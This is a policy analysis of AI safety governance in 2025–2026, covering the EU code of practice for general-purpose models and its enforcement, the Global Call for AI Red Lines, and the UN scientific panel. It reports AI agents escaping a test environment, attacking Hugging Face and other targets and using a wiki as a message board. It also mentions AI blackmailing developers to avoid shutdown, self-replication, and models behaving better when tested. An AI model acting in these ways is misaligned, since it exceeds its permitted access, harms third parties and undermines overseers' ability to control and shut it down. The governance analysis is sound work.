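The Commission invited applications in the summer of 2024, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part. The Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
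|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Several of them already worked on catastrophic risk. Privitera had helped Bengio write the International AI Safety Report, Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Anderljung worked at GovAI. Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, was better known for criticizing technology companies' political power.

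The Commission said it chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, while trying to balance gender and nationality. These criteria are too broad to show whether it wanted Bengio for his views on loss of control or only for his scientific reputation. The chairs described themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking" in a statement that appears in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute.

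The drafters published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. After each, participants sent comments and the chairs revised the text. The final version was due in May but appeared on 10 July. The chairs had only partial control, because AI Office staff ran the process, and the Commission and the EU's member states had to judge the result adequate.

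### Three provisions through the drafts

| | AI Act, 2024 | First draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Examples in the preamble, no fixed list | Six, including loss of control and large-scale discrimination | Four compulsory, discrimination optional | The same four, plus a search for others |
| Outside evaluation | Possible, not compulsory | Developers to allow it where appropriate | Compulsory before release, with exceptions | Compulsory, with exceptions |
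| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Little more detail than the Act | Deadlines by type of harm | Deadlines from two to 15 days |

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin said the drafters "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk. The first draft listed six risks, including AI systems automating AI research. The second draft no longer gave that risk its own heading, but still had one for discrimination. The third draft made assessing the risk of discrimination optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that developers could now ignore risks to fundamental rights.

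The final text requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Loss of control covers cases where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its definition mentions deception, self-replication and models that improve AI by themselves, so automated AI research remained in the Code as part of this risk. The Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit some of this behaviour, but the Code only requires developers to assess the risk and keep it at a level they can justify as acceptable.

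Companies objected more to outside evaluation. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the Act does not require it. In February 2025 senior lobbyists from both companies publicly attacked the Code, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing it.

The Code kept the requirement that signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before releasing it. A developer is exempt if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions give developers a good deal of discretion, since developers make the first judgement about whether two models are similar. After release, the developer must give some outside researchers free access and promise not to sue them for testing in good faith.

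The rules on incidents caused less public argument. Signatories have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or fundamental rights. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

### Who signed

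Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft also signed. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

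xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the hardest part for every developer to accept. But a company might sign easily because the chapter mostly describes what it already does. Signatories also knew that the Commission could not fine them for another year.

Some company documents draw on the Code. A developer's safety framework from November 2025, which the evaluation group METR (2025) hosts on its website, uses the Code's four risks as its main categories. This shows that the developer adopted the Code's vocabulary, but not that it withheld or changed a model because of the Code.

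### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it expected to continue, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. Since 2 August 2026, it has had formal powers to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict a model's sale in the EU or recall it. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explained.

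Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

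According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to explain why, and some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of these requests. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

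The requests were probably binding, though Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but requests about general-purpose models rest on Article 91, which lets the Commission require documents. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to either kind of request.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to an account of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient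 and asked for more. Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing those and not a new step.

The incident-reporting rules worked less well. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Independent researchers revealed that agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no report about that incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

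News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident. Between May and July, OpenAI agents made 14,666 changes to a German wiki and used it as a message board, according to researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Asked about this in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but his quoted remarks did not specify which incident it covered. The Next Web interpreted this as a report on the wiki incident in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had never reported that incident.

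The Code may explain part of the problem, because its reporting deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm. Thousands of agents filling a wiki fit neither category cleanly, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Safety researchers would want to hear about such behaviour before it causes harm, but a rule based on harm can allow developers not to report it. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

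It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. According to MLex (2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, but does not specify what happens when a model escapes from a closed test. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

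Four members of the European Parliament disagreed, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They said current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

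The Code might offer a way around this. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept the promises they made by signing it, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. The Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. But signing the Code cannot widen the Act's scope, so a company could still argue that the AI Office has no power to punish what happened in a laboratory.

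By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a fine or a recall. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that information requests alone "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". AFP reported that the AI Office had about 125 staff, which Benifei considered far too few.

### Criticism from both sides

Campaigners complained that developers had too much access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, reported in April 2025 that developers had attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit short written questions in crowded online meetings. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the drafters took feedback through "provider workshops", a survey and the working groups.

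Defenders of the companies' greater access to the chairs could argue that only developers know how some tests work in practice, and that the Code would be of little use if none of them signed it. These are good reasons to consult companies, but they do not require giving them more time with the chairs than everyone else. Access did not always get the companies what they wanted, since the chairs kept the external evaluations that the companies had attacked.

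The Future Society, which supported strong safety rules, complained that the final text had become weaker. It objected, among other things, that the AI Office would receive a developer's safety report only when the model went on sale, too late to prevent a dangerous release. The final months of drafting were the least open. Participants saw no complete draft between March and July, so it is hard to know who asked for particular changes.

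Companies, by contrast, complained that the drafters had given too much weight to speculative dangers such as loss of control. Human rights groups objected on similar grounds when the drafters made it optional to consider discrimination, because AI systems were already discriminating against people while loss of control was still hypothetical.

The drafters had a legal reason for their choice. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and much less advanced systems, which other parts of the Act cover, can discriminate in hiring or lending. This defence works fairly well for discrimination but does not settle how much attention loss of control deserves. The final Code also partly accommodated the rights groups by requiring developers to look for risks beyond the four. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules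 and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights beside the Code's four risks.

The incidents of 2026 made the fear of losing control look less speculative, and Benifei said the Act had correctly anticipated agents going rogue. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers but did not permanently escape human control, so the incidents support monitoring this risk more than they support predictions of catastrophe.

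### What would have happened without these drafters

The safety researchers' claim to influence is unusually easy to test because they drafted the text and it changed between drafts. But under process tracing, their role counts as leverage only if the rules they wrote differ from what other drafters would have written.

A Code would almost certainly have been written without the safety researchers. The Act required the AI Office to arrange one, and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate Code was ready by August 2025. AI Office staff or company lawyers might have drafted the Code instead. Many developers had also promised at the Seoul summit to define thresholds for dangerous models, so they would have had policies on biological weapons and cyber-attacks anyway.

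Loss of control was already in the Act before the drafters began work on the Code. The Act's preamble mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken directly from the Bletchley Declaration, along with models that copy themselves. Other drafters would have had good reason to include the risk in some form, but they could have left it as an example. Bengio and his colleagues defined it in detail and made it one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The advocates may also have influenced the Bletchley text, in which case some of the credit belongs to their earlier work.

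The drafters also took most of the incident-reporting deadlines for general-purpose models from the Act, which already set limits of two, ten and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They added a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and a mention of models copying themselves to outside systems. A drafter without an interest in AI safety would probably not have thought to mention self-copying.

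The Act itself created the duty to report, so the Code's drafters deserve little credit for OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face attack. The Act may still have mattered. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered OpenAI's recent incidents.

The rule on independent testing is the best evidence that safety researchers influenced the Code. The Act's preamble allowed either internal or independent testing, "as appropriate", and the companies would have preferred to keep that choice. The drafters made independent testing the default and kept it despite opposition from the companies and the American government. Company lawyers writing the chapter would probably have removed this rule first. AI Office officials might have kept it, since many regulators like outside checks, but they would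 have faced the same pressure without Bengio's scientific authority. There is no public record of the private discussions that could show whether that authority mattered.

The researchers therefore helped create an obligation, at least for developers that signed. Their influence came from a job the Commission gave them rather than from public pressure, as in Haas's account of experts who take official posts. That influence would be difficult to repeat in a government that did not want their help, and it may not last in Brussels either, because the Code's role shrinks once Europe adopts a formal technical standard for these duties. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already calling for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight in September 2026.

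Evidence that the Code changed developers' conduct is harder to find. Leading developers had hired outside testers before the Code existed, so their still doing so proves little. Better evidence would be a developer that gave evaluators more access, or delayed a release, because of the Code. Companies may have given the AI Office such evidence when it asked them about external evaluation, but Regnier declined to tell AFP what they had answered.

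## The call for AI red lines, measured against its own deadline

Developers that sign the EU Code promise to manage the risks of their models, while the Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to ban some uses and behaviours of AI in every country. Its deadline of the end of 2026 makes the campaign easier to judge than most.

### Launch and signatories

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. CeSIA and The Future Society organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and 20 partner groups, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 70 organisations and 200 people had signed, including ten Nobel laureates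 and nine former heads of state or ministers.

By the end of July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed the call, according to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They came from rival countries and companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign as companies, but Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, did.

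The politicians listed on the website are mostly former leaders, such as Enrico Letta of Italy, or serving legislators, such as Benifei, and none was running a government. The organisers invited only people and groups "of significant standing or achievement" and checked each submission before publishing it.

### What the signatories ask for

The signatories warn of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and say that meaningful human control of AI may soon become much harder. They ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are by then "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

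The call does not specify any red lines. Its organisers explain on the website that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", because scientists and diplomats should define them together. They offer ten examples, including bans on mass surveillance and on AI systems that people cannot switch off. They also say any treaty should contain a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

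The deadline did not fit the organisers' own plan, which ends with a General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them. Even if every step had succeeded on time, the talks would only have been starting in December 2026. Supporters of the campaign wrote more cautiously of a "political agreement" in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website. Governments can reach a political agreement faster than a treaty, but it would probably lack the enforcement that the signatories want. The landmine treaty took little more than a year to negotiate, but its campaigners already knew exactly what they wanted to ban.

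### Limits on uses and limits on behaviours

A limit on use forbids people from doing something with AI, even though the AI can do it. A limit on behaviour requires developers to build systems that will not do it, whatever a user asks. The OECD post illustrates the difference with surveillance. Under a limit on use, a model might be able to track people in public places, but nobody could lawfully deploy it for that. Under a limit on behaviour, the model would have to be unable to follow a neighbour's movements, even for a user with a legitimate reason.

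Governments can enforce a limit on how people use AI much as they enforce other criminal law, by catching and punishing offenders. A limit on how AI systems behave has to work before a system is released, because a fine would not undo a permanent loss of control. Supporters therefore want developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limit, just as the operator of a nuclear power station must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely.

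For either kind of red line, a treaty has to settle what it forbids, what measurement shows a violation, who checks, and what happens after a breach. The answers can differ a lot between red lines, as they do for nuclear launch decisions and self-replication, both on the organisers' list.

### Nuclear launch decisions

The organisers suggest a ban on delegating "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The launch order is easy to define, since either a person gives it or a machine does. But an AI system could interpret radar data as showing an attack and recommend a response to a president who had ten minutes to decide. The president would still give the order, but perhaps without a real chance to question the advice.

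A treaty could ban AI from the whole nuclear command system or only from the final decision to use the weapons. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council of catastrophe if states integrated AI into nuclear command systems, but he stated a narrower rule, that humans alone must decide to use the weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

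No test of an AI model could show whether a state had complied. The threshold would have to be a procedural rule, such as requiring two authorised people to confirm every launch order and at least one of them to have seen the original warning data. Verification would be very difficult, because a state that showed inspectors its command system might also show them how to disable it. The parties would probably have to rely on one another's declarations. After a breach they could protest, withdraw or go to the Security Council, where five nuclear-armed states have a veto.

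Even so, this is probably the easiest red line to agree on. Leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the decision to launch, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Because leaders already want to keep that decision, a treaty might change little at first. It would matter most if a government feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. That fear led the Soviet Union to build a partly automatic launch system in the 1980s.

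### Self-replication without authorisation

The organisers' example would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Replication is easier to define than some other behaviours because it consists of acts that an investigator can identify. The OECD post contrasts it with "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from ordinary work, since a system that acquires more computing power may need it for a task.

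The post recommends that drafters describe one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then narrow the grey area between them by studying further cases. It is clearly unacceptable for an agent to secretly copy its parameters to a server outside the company. An agent that uses an account its user gave it to start twenty more copies of itself to finish a job is in the grey area. The phrase "significantly improving" is even harder to apply, because a model might write part of its successor's code on an engineer's instructions.

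The word "capable" would make the ban very broad, because it would cover any system that could copy itself under some instructions, even if it never did. A model that programs well and can run cloud servers might already qualify.

The threshold would have to be a test result. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 times to get a model to copy itself and it never does. If the trials are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no copying is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If users put the model in a million similar situations, it could still copy itself up to 3,000 times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials in which the model never copies itself.

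Even this would not be enough, as the OECD post points out, because some users search for instructions that defeat a model's safeguards. Models that recognise tests may also behave better in them than elsewhere. A treaty would therefore need both a numerical limit and testers who try to make the model fail.

To check compliance, the organisers propose an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. National governments would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. Two precedents on the organisers' website show why inspection matters. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

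An inspector would also need to know what counts as proof. The OECD post asks whether developers could prove that their systems would stay within a red line, and its answer for many current language models is "probably they cannot". It argues that developers should then redesign their systems. If regulators applied this standard strictly, a ban on self-replication could keep many of today's leading models off the market. A ban with that effect would be one of the most demanding rules any government has considered for AI, although the organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

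If a model did copy itself, a government could fine its developer or withdraw the licence, but neither would retrieve the copy. The treaty would also need an agreed way for countries to find and shut down copies on one another's territory.

### The route to an agreement

The organisers described the steps on their website as possible "complementary pathways", so they did not promise to complete them all. But the steps are the best available evidence of what they thought an agreement would require.

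| Proposed step | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneering countries raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies | AI safety was on the G7 agenda, but the declaration that followed prohibits nothing | Partly met |
| The UN Panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel's September brief dealt with AI agents and misalignment | Not met |
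| States endorse first red lines at the India summit in February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop there and reported no endorsement | Not met |
| The Global Dialogue in Geneva lists red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | Months later, governments still had no agreed limits | Not met |
| A General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | Neither, with a few weeks left | Not met |

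The most progress came through France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that political leaders and heads of AI companies held talks at the G7 summit in Evian in June, and that President Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November to continue them. The participants produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

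The Paris signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, reports on serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down a model's operations "within their control". This commitment resembles the organisers' proposed ban on AI that nobody can switch off, but it would not work on a copy that had left the company's computers. The signatories did not agree to prohibit any use or behaviour.

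CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). It contained no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The declaration was the closest thing to a success for the Global Call, and CeSIA, as a lead organiser, had good reason to claim it as one, which makes its criticism more credible. The campaign's progress account mentions no results in the G20 or BRICS. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), but that presidency is not until 2027.

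The campaign had unusually good connections to the UN Panel. A United Nations transcript shows that Ressa, who announced the Call, and Bengio, who signed it, were co-chairs of the panel when they presented its first findings. But they were only two of its 40 members, and its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026). The panel could probably report on whether anyone can measure self-replication reliably, but not recommend a ban on it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the panel's September brief, which covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

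India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The call's organisers had hoped that governments would turn the promises companies had made in Seoul into shared risk thresholds, which each country could then write into its regulations and its contracts for buying AI. The governments issued a New Delhi Declaration but apparently did not endorse red lines. The organisers would surely have publicised an endorsement, and their later account of the summit mentions only their own workshop. An endorsement would have had little force anyway. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* notes that the summits still have no permanent secretariat and that each host sets the agenda.

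In late November Guterres was still asking governments to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, which suggests that they had not agreed on red lines in Geneva in July. He gave them a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), which is well past the campaign's deadline. The next Global Dialogue is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

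The last step depended on the others, because the Assembly could not welcome red lines that nobody had defined. The United States was also openly hostile. In September Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Autonomous weapons were one of the organisers' ten examples and had a much longer diplomatic history, but even there governments had only just agreed to continue talks until 2028.

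### Officials who use the phrase

The idea of red lines did better than the plan for an agreement. On 7 September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that countries that host or supply AI developers should agree on red lines. He said that AI which "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being switched off "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and planned to write to the companies (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

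Türk went beyond a slogan by describing behaviours that a treaty could name. But he cannot commit any state, and he asked governments to agree on limits because they had not done so. An official commits to a red line by naming the limit, accepting it for their own government or company, and saying how others can check compliance.

It is also unclear whether the campaign influenced him. Mary Robinson, who signed the Call, once held his post, so the campaign has a plausible link to his office. But the scientists at IDAIS were already using the phrase in 2024, and OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment only two months before he spoke. These could explain his warning even if the campaign had no influence on him.

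Some people propose limits without calling them red lines. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Security Council in September for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. This is a specific limit on use, though most countries have already renounced such weapons. It would restrict developers more if it also required that their models refuse to help and that outsiders test whether they do.

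The organisers count their supporters generously. They list US Vice-President Vance among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with his attack in Paris on excessive regulation. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The organisers also cite companies' safety policies as red lines already in use, quoting OpenAI's policy of halting development at a critical level of cyber capability until it has adequate safeguards. The organisers define a red line as allowing no exceptions, but this policy sets a conditional threshold, because OpenAI may continue once it judges the safeguards good enough.

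### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month after the Global Call, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both documents.

The two campaigns sought different kinds of support. The Global Call's organisers vetted eminent people who might help them gain access at the UN, where diplomats tend to listen to figures such as former presidents. The Future of Life Institute invited anyone to sign and collected well over 100,000 names, including celebrities and political figures from left and right. Legislators may care more about a demand that many voters share than about an eminent signatory.

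The Statement is clearer than the Global Call about what should be prohibited. It calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans, whereas a government that supported the Global Call could choose almost any prohibition. But the Statement has no deadline, diplomatic route or enforcement plan. Negotiators would still have to decide how to recognise superintelligence before someone built it, and who would judge whether scientists agreed. Governments could also lift the ban, so it is closer to an indefinite pause than to a red line.

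### Whether vague lines can be negotiated

A critic could object that the Global Call attracted so many signatures because its organisers left out everything the signatories might dispute. PauseAI and OpenAI's chief scientist can both support "red lines" while disagreeing about whether OpenAI should train its next model. Diplomats will face that disagreement when they have to choose actual limits, and the signatures do not show which limits anyone would accept.

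The organisers reply that a campaign should not dictate technical definitions. They also argue for starting with prohibitions because these require so little agreement. At the launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA said that even countries with no common plan for AI had to agree on "what AI must never do", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). According to the campaign's website, participants in every workshop independently raised the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harm to children.

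The reply is reasonable for the original appeal. Governments often agree to negotiate before they have a text, and scientists who insisted on their own wording might lose governments that would have accepted something similar. The workshops are less persuasive because the same organisers ran them and had published their own examples of red lines, so it is not surprising that the same dangers kept coming up. People also agree on dangers much more easily than on thresholds.

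The organisers left the hard work to negotiators and gave them 15 months to do it. By July 2026, some of the examples on the website had become more detailed. One concerns AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This is more precise than "dangerous cyber capabilities", but someone would still have to decide whose repairs to measure and for how long.

Specialised bodies may be better placed to write such definitions. The organisers point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in March 2026 reported on how AI could help people misuse chemistry. Its work covers only one danger and will not produce a general treaty on AI, but its member states already accept its inspections.

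## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 governments agreed to create a panel of scientists to write reports about AI and a yearly meeting to discuss them. No UN body can inspect AI systems the way inspectors check chemical weapons sites.

### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly set the rules for both bodies in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

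The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. Each year they must write a report that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they can add shorter briefs as needed. The yearly report must inform policy without prescribing it. The panel cannot require developers to provide information, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish.

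Neither body may deal with military AI. The panel has taken this to rule out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. Two of the ten examples that the Global Call's organisers suggested, on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, are therefore outside its remit.

The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. According to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026), António Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The Assembly appointed his list in February 2026, over American opposition. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United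 States, China and Germany. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa.

The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and asked for voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, for money or help in kind. With so few donors, the panel could struggle if one or two stopped contributing. The UN's digital technology office, under the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, runs the panel's secretariat.

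The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can take part. The Assembly listed seven themes for it. The first is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and another covers transparency and human oversight. The rest are the needs of countries with little AI capacity, the social and economic effects of AI, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, and open-source software and models. Advocates have an obvious place to raise loss of control, but most of the agenda covers other subjects.

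### What changed in the negotiations

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution, which went through at least five drafts. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised the first consultations. The earlier wording below comes from that paper, two later drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

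| Subject | Earlier proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The panel scans the horizon and gives early warnings (February) | The panel summarises existing research |
| Choosing members | An independent committee of 20 appoints them (May) | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates are encouraged to disclose them (second revision) | Candidates must disclose them |
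| Military AI | Mentioned only as a limit on the Global Digital Compact (second revision) | Outside the work of both bodies |
| Political result in 2027 | Governments negotiate a declaration (July) | Governments hold consultations on "common understandings" |

The change to the political result was probably the most important one for advocates. In the second revision, the drafters planned only a chapter on AI governance within the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which governments had promised both bodies. In the third, on 24 June, they called for a separate resolution on AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. By 17 July, in the fourth revision, which the United Nations published, they had replaced this with "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration that companies and campaign groups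 could also endorse. The final version includes neither the negotiations nor the declaration.

The Global Call's organisers could have sought to have red lines included in a declaration. "Common understandings on priority areas" could turn out to be only a list of topics.

The published drafts do not record which governments asked for these changes. Military powers may have insisted on excluding military AI, or the negotiators may have been repeating a limit that everyone had accepted, since the Compact already applied only to non-military matters.

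Whether the panel's independence suffered is also debatable. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the first full draft, in March, proposed a body of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a second committee of 40. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) describes the second committee as elected by the General Assembly. Merging the two removed a layer of advisers whom states would have elected, but it left one official, the Secretary-General, to choose the candidates.

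The signatories of a letter published in April by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 feared corporate capture and domination by states. They asked that panel members be required to disclose their interests throughout their terms. The second revision only encouraged disclosure. On 17 June, in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the digital rights group Global Partners Digital expressed "serious concerns" about the talks, and a week later the third revision made disclosure compulsory. The timing is consistent with rights groups having influenced the rule, but some governments may have wanted it too. The groups had less success with their complaint that governments would dominate the Dialogue and that it would overlap with existing forums (Derechos Digitales, *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*). Their main concern is human rights and digital rights rather than catastrophic risk.

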